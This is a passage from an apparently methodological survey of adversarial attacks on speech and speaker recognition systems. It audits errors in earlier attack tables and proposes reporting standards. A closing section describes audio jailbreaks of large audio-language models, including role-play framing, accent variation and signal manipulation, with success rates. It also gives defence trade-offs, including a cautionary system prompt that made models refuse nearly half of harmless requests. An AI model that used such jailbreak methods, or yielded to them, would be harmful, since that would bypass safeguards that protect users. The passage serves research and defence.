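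The module is still the more useful label for an engineer deciding what to repair. It is a poor basis for comparing success rates, because attacks on the same module can rely on very different assumptions about the attacker. Carlini and Wagner's attack and Devil's Whisper both target the acoustic model, but the first needs a private copy of the system and the second works on commercial products.

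### How the 2020 tables were made

Abdullah and colleagues took the entries in their attack tables from the original papers, then emailed the papers' authors and added the replies. Their marks for the conditions of each attack have these meanings:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ✓ | The attack will work |
| ? | The paper gives no information |
| ✗+ | The authors didn't test it but expect it to work |
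| ✗− | The authors didn't test it and expect it to fail |
| ✗? | The authors didn't test it and aren't sure |
| ✗ | The authors didn't reply, and the survey's authors expect it to fail |

Asking the authors was a sensible way to fill gaps, and the marks show where the answers came from. A reader who skims the table will still misread it, because every kind of cross stands for an opinion. The table has no mark for an attack that someone tested and found not to work. Carlini and Wagner reported that their recordings stopped working after playback through a loudspeaker, but the table marks that condition as untested.

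The column on transferability has six ticks and twelve crosses. Ten of the crosses mean that the authors expected their attack to fail on other models, one marks uncertainty, and one is the survey's own guess. Two-thirds of the column therefore reports opinions rather than test results. The survey's separate experiment with DeepSpeech is much better evidence, even though what it proved was later disputed.

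Authors probably know their own attacks best, but they can only judge the version they built. For example, Carlini and Wagner's entry is one of the ten pessimistic entries, but Chen and colleagues later made a modified version of the same method transfer.

### Which gaps have since been filled

One of the three gaps the tables showed was in attacks on speaker recognition, for which Abdullah and colleagues counted only three papers in 2020. That gap has closed, at least in the number of papers. Kamel and colleagues searched five databases for papers published from 2010 to March 2026, found 4,632 distinct records, examined the full text of 1,956 and included 86. Their count is broader because it also covers poisoned training data and cloned voices, but the growth is clear. The 86 studies are hard to compare because they use different datasets, models and measures, and Kamel and colleagues did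 not repeat any of the attacks under common conditions.

The second gap was in reporting the effort an attack requires. Besides the missing query counts, preparation time was missing for thirteen of the eighteen attacks. Later papers on query-based attacks, such as *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, usually report query counts because their purpose is to reduce them. Reporting of preparation time and the effort needed to get past a defence is still patchy.

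The third gap was defence against attacks that arrive by telephone. Abdullah and colleagues found no mechanism for this and considered the gap especially important because such attacks suit real surveillance systems. Researchers have since tested detectors of synthetic speech, which offer some defence against cloned voices, on audio sent through phone networks, but even strong systems made many errors.

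The gap appears to remain open for altered speech such as Kenansville's. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues tested two existing defences against their own attack. The detector that compares part of a transcript with the whole did no better than guessing. This is plausible because Kenansville damages each stretch of speech separately, so cutting the recording changes little. Adversarial training made the model slightly more robust but considerably less accurate, and few vendors would accept that trade-off.

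### How far to trust a single entry

Devil's Whisper appears as black-box in one of the 2020 tables and as direct in another, but no attack can be both against the same model.

The attack is labelled both "direct" and "black-box" because it uses more than one model. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the attackers trained a local model to approximate the commercial one. Recordings prepared on that model alone transferred poorly, so the attackers added a large open-source recogniser. "Direct" describes what they did to their own models, and "black-box" describes what they knew about the target. Both labels are right, but the tables don't show that they refer to different systems. The no-box entry for Kenansville has the same problem.

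The survey's text seems less up to date than its tables on Devil's Whisper. It omits the attack from its list of black-box attacks. It names CommanderSong as the only optimization attack that has transferred to another model, although the table gives Devil's Whisper a tick for transferability. It also says that the few clean attacks that work over the air need white-box knowledge, which the table contradicts. Perhaps the authors added Devil's Whisper to the tables late and didn't revise the discussion.

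The same passage also wrongly describes the attack by Qin and colleagues as over-the-air, although the table correctly lists it as file-only.

Other entries conflict with the original papers:

- The table gives no preparation time for Carlini and Wagner, who reported about an hour per recording.
- It gives their attack 1,000 queries, whereas the paper mentions a limit of 5,000 search steps for speech and 20,000 for music.
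- It lists a distance of half a metre for the black-box attack in *Hidden Voice Commands*, whose authors played commands to phones from about three metres away.
- It puts a plus sign, which means untested, beside the attack by Kreuk and colleagues under speaker recognition, the one task they did attack.

The companion website by Abdullah and colleagues contains a worse error. Its legend for the table of defences swaps the meanings of the tick and the cross. In the paper, a tick means that a defence works, and a cross means that it doesn't or that nobody has shown that it does. The detector by Yang and colleagues, which compares transcripts, has a tick for speech recognition and a cross for speaker recognition. By the website's legend, it would fail for speech recognition and work for speaker recognition, where there are no transcripts to compare, so the paper's legend must be the right one.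 Even that legend doesn't suit every column, because a tick under "additional hardware" means that the defence needs extra equipment, which is a drawback.

The other surveys also contain errors. Kamel and colleagues twice describe a text-to-speech deepfake as over-the-line and say their comparison table makes this explicit, but the table lists both routes. Chen and colleagues put Carlini and Wagner's figures of −15 to −45 dB in a column of signal-to-noise ratios, where negative values would mean that the noise is louder than the signal.

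These errors don't change the broad pattern of 2020, when most optimization attacks needed full access and worked only on files. But they make it unwise to quote a single cell without checking the original paper.

### When two success rates seem to rank two attacks

The comparison table in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* lists success rates of 100% for Carlini and Wagner's older attack and about 50% for Devil's Whisper, both for audio delivered as files. On these figures, the older attack succeeds about twice as often.

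Both attacks are targeted, but their tasks differ. Carlini and Wagner altered ordinary speech so that it would be transcribed as randomly chosen phrases, and they counted only exact transcripts as successes. Chen, Yuan and colleagues hid commands in songs so that a device would carry them out.

Access makes a bigger difference. Carlini and Wagner had every weight of DeepSpeech, while Devil's Whisper used about 1,500 queries to someone else's service. With full access, Devil's Whisper would probably also reach about 100%, because it builds on CommanderSong, which the same comparison table lists at 100% for white-box attacks on files. Without access to the target's weights, Carlini and Wagner's search would need a surrogate, and recordings made this way failed to transfer in the 2020 experiment.

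Changing the route to a loudspeaker has a similar effect. For that route, the table gives two figures for Devil's Whisper, one from the lenient test of commands and one from the smaller count of plays at close range.

| Conditions | Carlini and Wagner | Devil's Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| As published, file | 100% | About 50% |
| Full access to the target, file | 100% | Probably about 100% |
| No access to the target's weights, file | 0% on sister models | About 50% |
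| Through a loudspeaker | 0% | 58% of plays, or 98% of commands |

The third row is an imperfect match because the 0% comes from tests on other DeepSpeech models and the 50% from tests on commercial services. The 0% also comes from an attack that was not designed to transfer. Even so, the original ranking does not hold in any of the matched rows.

The remaining comparison is loudness, where most of the apparent gap comes from comparing speech with music on two different scales. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations averaged −31 dB for speech on their peak-based scale, and Chen and colleagues list signal-to-noise ratios of 9.39 to 13.36 dB for Devil's Whisper on files. Dropping the minus sign and subtracting would make Devil's Whisper 18 to 22 dB louder. However, Devil's Whisper used music, for which Carlini and Wagner's attack needed −20 dB. If the music's peak is five times its root-mean-square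 amplitude (14 dB) and the perturbation's peak is three times its own (9.5 dB), the signal-to-noise ratio of Carlini and Wagner's attack is 20 − 14 + 9.5 = 15.5 dB, and the difference shrinks to between 2 and 6 dB. The exact result depends on the recordings.

The two attacks answered different questions: whether a perturbation exists for almost any phrase, and whether an outsider can get commands into products on sale. Readers could see this from the results alone if every paper on an attack reported at least the following:

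1. The output the attacker needed, and what counted as a success: an exact transcript, some of the words, or any error.
2. What the percentage counts (recordings, commands or plays), and how many attempts each one had.
3. The target's name, version and test date, with its error rate on similar audio without an attack. For speaker verification, this includes the threshold and separate rates for false acceptances and false rejections.
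4. What the attacker knew about each component, which model the attacker prepared the audio on, and how that model is related to the target.
5. The number of queries to the target, including any used to choose among finished recordings, and what each reply contained.
6. The preparation time and the hardware.
7. The route, with the codec or phone network, or the loudspeaker, microphone, room and distance.
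8. The kind of original audio, the formula for loudness, and the result for ordinary noise of the same strength.
9. How many listeners noticed something odd, and how many understood the hidden words.

A paper on a defence should also report how the defence affects ordinary users and the strongest attack that took the defence into account. Lan and colleagues already ask for many of these items in their criteria for speaker recognition, but not for the number of attempts, which can determine the outcome of a comparison.

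### Models that answer speech

Large audio-language models take in speech and reply to it, so a transcript is no longer the output. Much of the security research on them concerns jailbreaks, which get a model to comply with harmful requests that it should refuse. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, sort these attacks into four layers according to where the attacker intervenes. The last column gives the nearest module in Chen and colleagues' scheme:

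| Layer | What the attacker changes | Nearest older module |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The words, or the context around the request | Language stages |
| Acoustic | The manner of speaking, such as accent or emotion | None |
| Signal | The waveform, by a search or by ordinary processing such as compression | Acoustic model or pre-processing |
| Embedding | The model's internal representation of the audio | Acoustic model |

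The old distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks fits badly here because the attacker wants help with one particular request but will accept any wording of the answer. Feng and colleagues therefore use a second language model to judge whether each answer is unsafe under a written policy, and the success rate is the share of unsafe answers. They compared the judge with human reviewers, but they accept that borderline cases depend on how it interprets the policy. Checking for an exact transcript does not require this kind of interpretation.

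The definition of an adversarial example only partly applies. A perturbation at the signal layer can still make the model recognise something that a person wouldn't hear. At the semantic layer, the model recognises the same words that a person hears, and the attack works even if the model interprets them correctly.

The older schemes have no equivalent of the acoustic layer. They do cover changing one's voice to attack speaker recognition, but in that task the correct output depends on the voice, whereas a model should refuse a harmful request in any accent. The acoustic layer also includes cases that are not attacks in the usual sense, since someone who naturally speaks with a certain accent could get a less safe answer without trying. Feng and colleagues raise this as a question of fairness.

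The attacker's access, by contrast, carries over almost unchanged. One published attack on the embedding layer needs full access to the model and another needs only partial access, while Feng and colleagues ran their own experiments with no access beyond questions and answers. They tried 100 harmful requests, in synthetic speech, on ten open models:

| Attack | Recordings per request | Success | Total time per request |
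|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7.1% | 3.3 seconds |
| A story or role-play around the request | 1 | 37.6% | 11.9 seconds |
| Different ways of speaking | 20 | 45.8% | 74.8 seconds |
| Different signal processing | 20 | 22.3% | 58.5 seconds |

An attack with 20 recordings counted as a success if any one of them worked, which makes the ranking by success rate unreliable. Twenty independent attempts with a 3% chance each would succeed about 46% of the time, and even the plain request worked 7.1% of the time on its first attempt. The main comparison does not include the plain request repeated twenty times, so it's hard to tell how much of the 45.8% success rate comes from the voices rather than the extra attempts. Feng and colleagues do report the extra time, and they conclude that the story-based attack is the more practical threat.

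Defences also involve a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. Without a defence, the models refused 17.1% of harmless requests. A filter that screened the audio raised this to 30.7%. It cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts read aloud from 17.6% to 0.4%, but barely affected the attack that varied the way of speaking, which succeeded 44.1% of the time. A system prompt that told the models to be careful cut that attack's success rate to 9.8%, but the models then refused 46.1% of harmless requests. A comparison based only on attack success would favour the prompt, even though few people would want an assistant that refuses nearly half of their harmless requests.

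The route and what people hear also matter, but this study gave the models every recording as a file and did not check whether listeners would find the recordings suspicious.

The four layers must be supplemented with older dimensions in two places. Feng and colleagues list backdoors triggered by emotion or accent under the acoustic layer, next to attacks that only change how a request sounds. The backdoors require poisoned training data and the others don't, so the stage of the attack needs its own entry, as in Kamel and colleagues' scheme. The embedding layer also overlaps with the signal layer. One attack in the embedding layer searches among the model's internal speech tokens and then turns the result back into sound, so the layer describes where the attacker searched, although the model still receives a recording.

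Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, organise the field by what can go wrong, under six headings: hallucination, robustness, safety, privacy, fairness and authentication. They find research on attacks well ahead of research on defences, as Abdullah and colleagues did for speech recognition in 2020. They also describe a choice about how to represent audio, which resembles the older choice about feature extraction. Compressing speech into discrete tokens may discard sounds that would have helped the model recognise a harmful request, while a continuous representation keeps those sounds but gives an attacker more to manipulate. A record of an attack on such a model should therefore include how the model represents audio, as the older schemes include what the attacker knows about the features.
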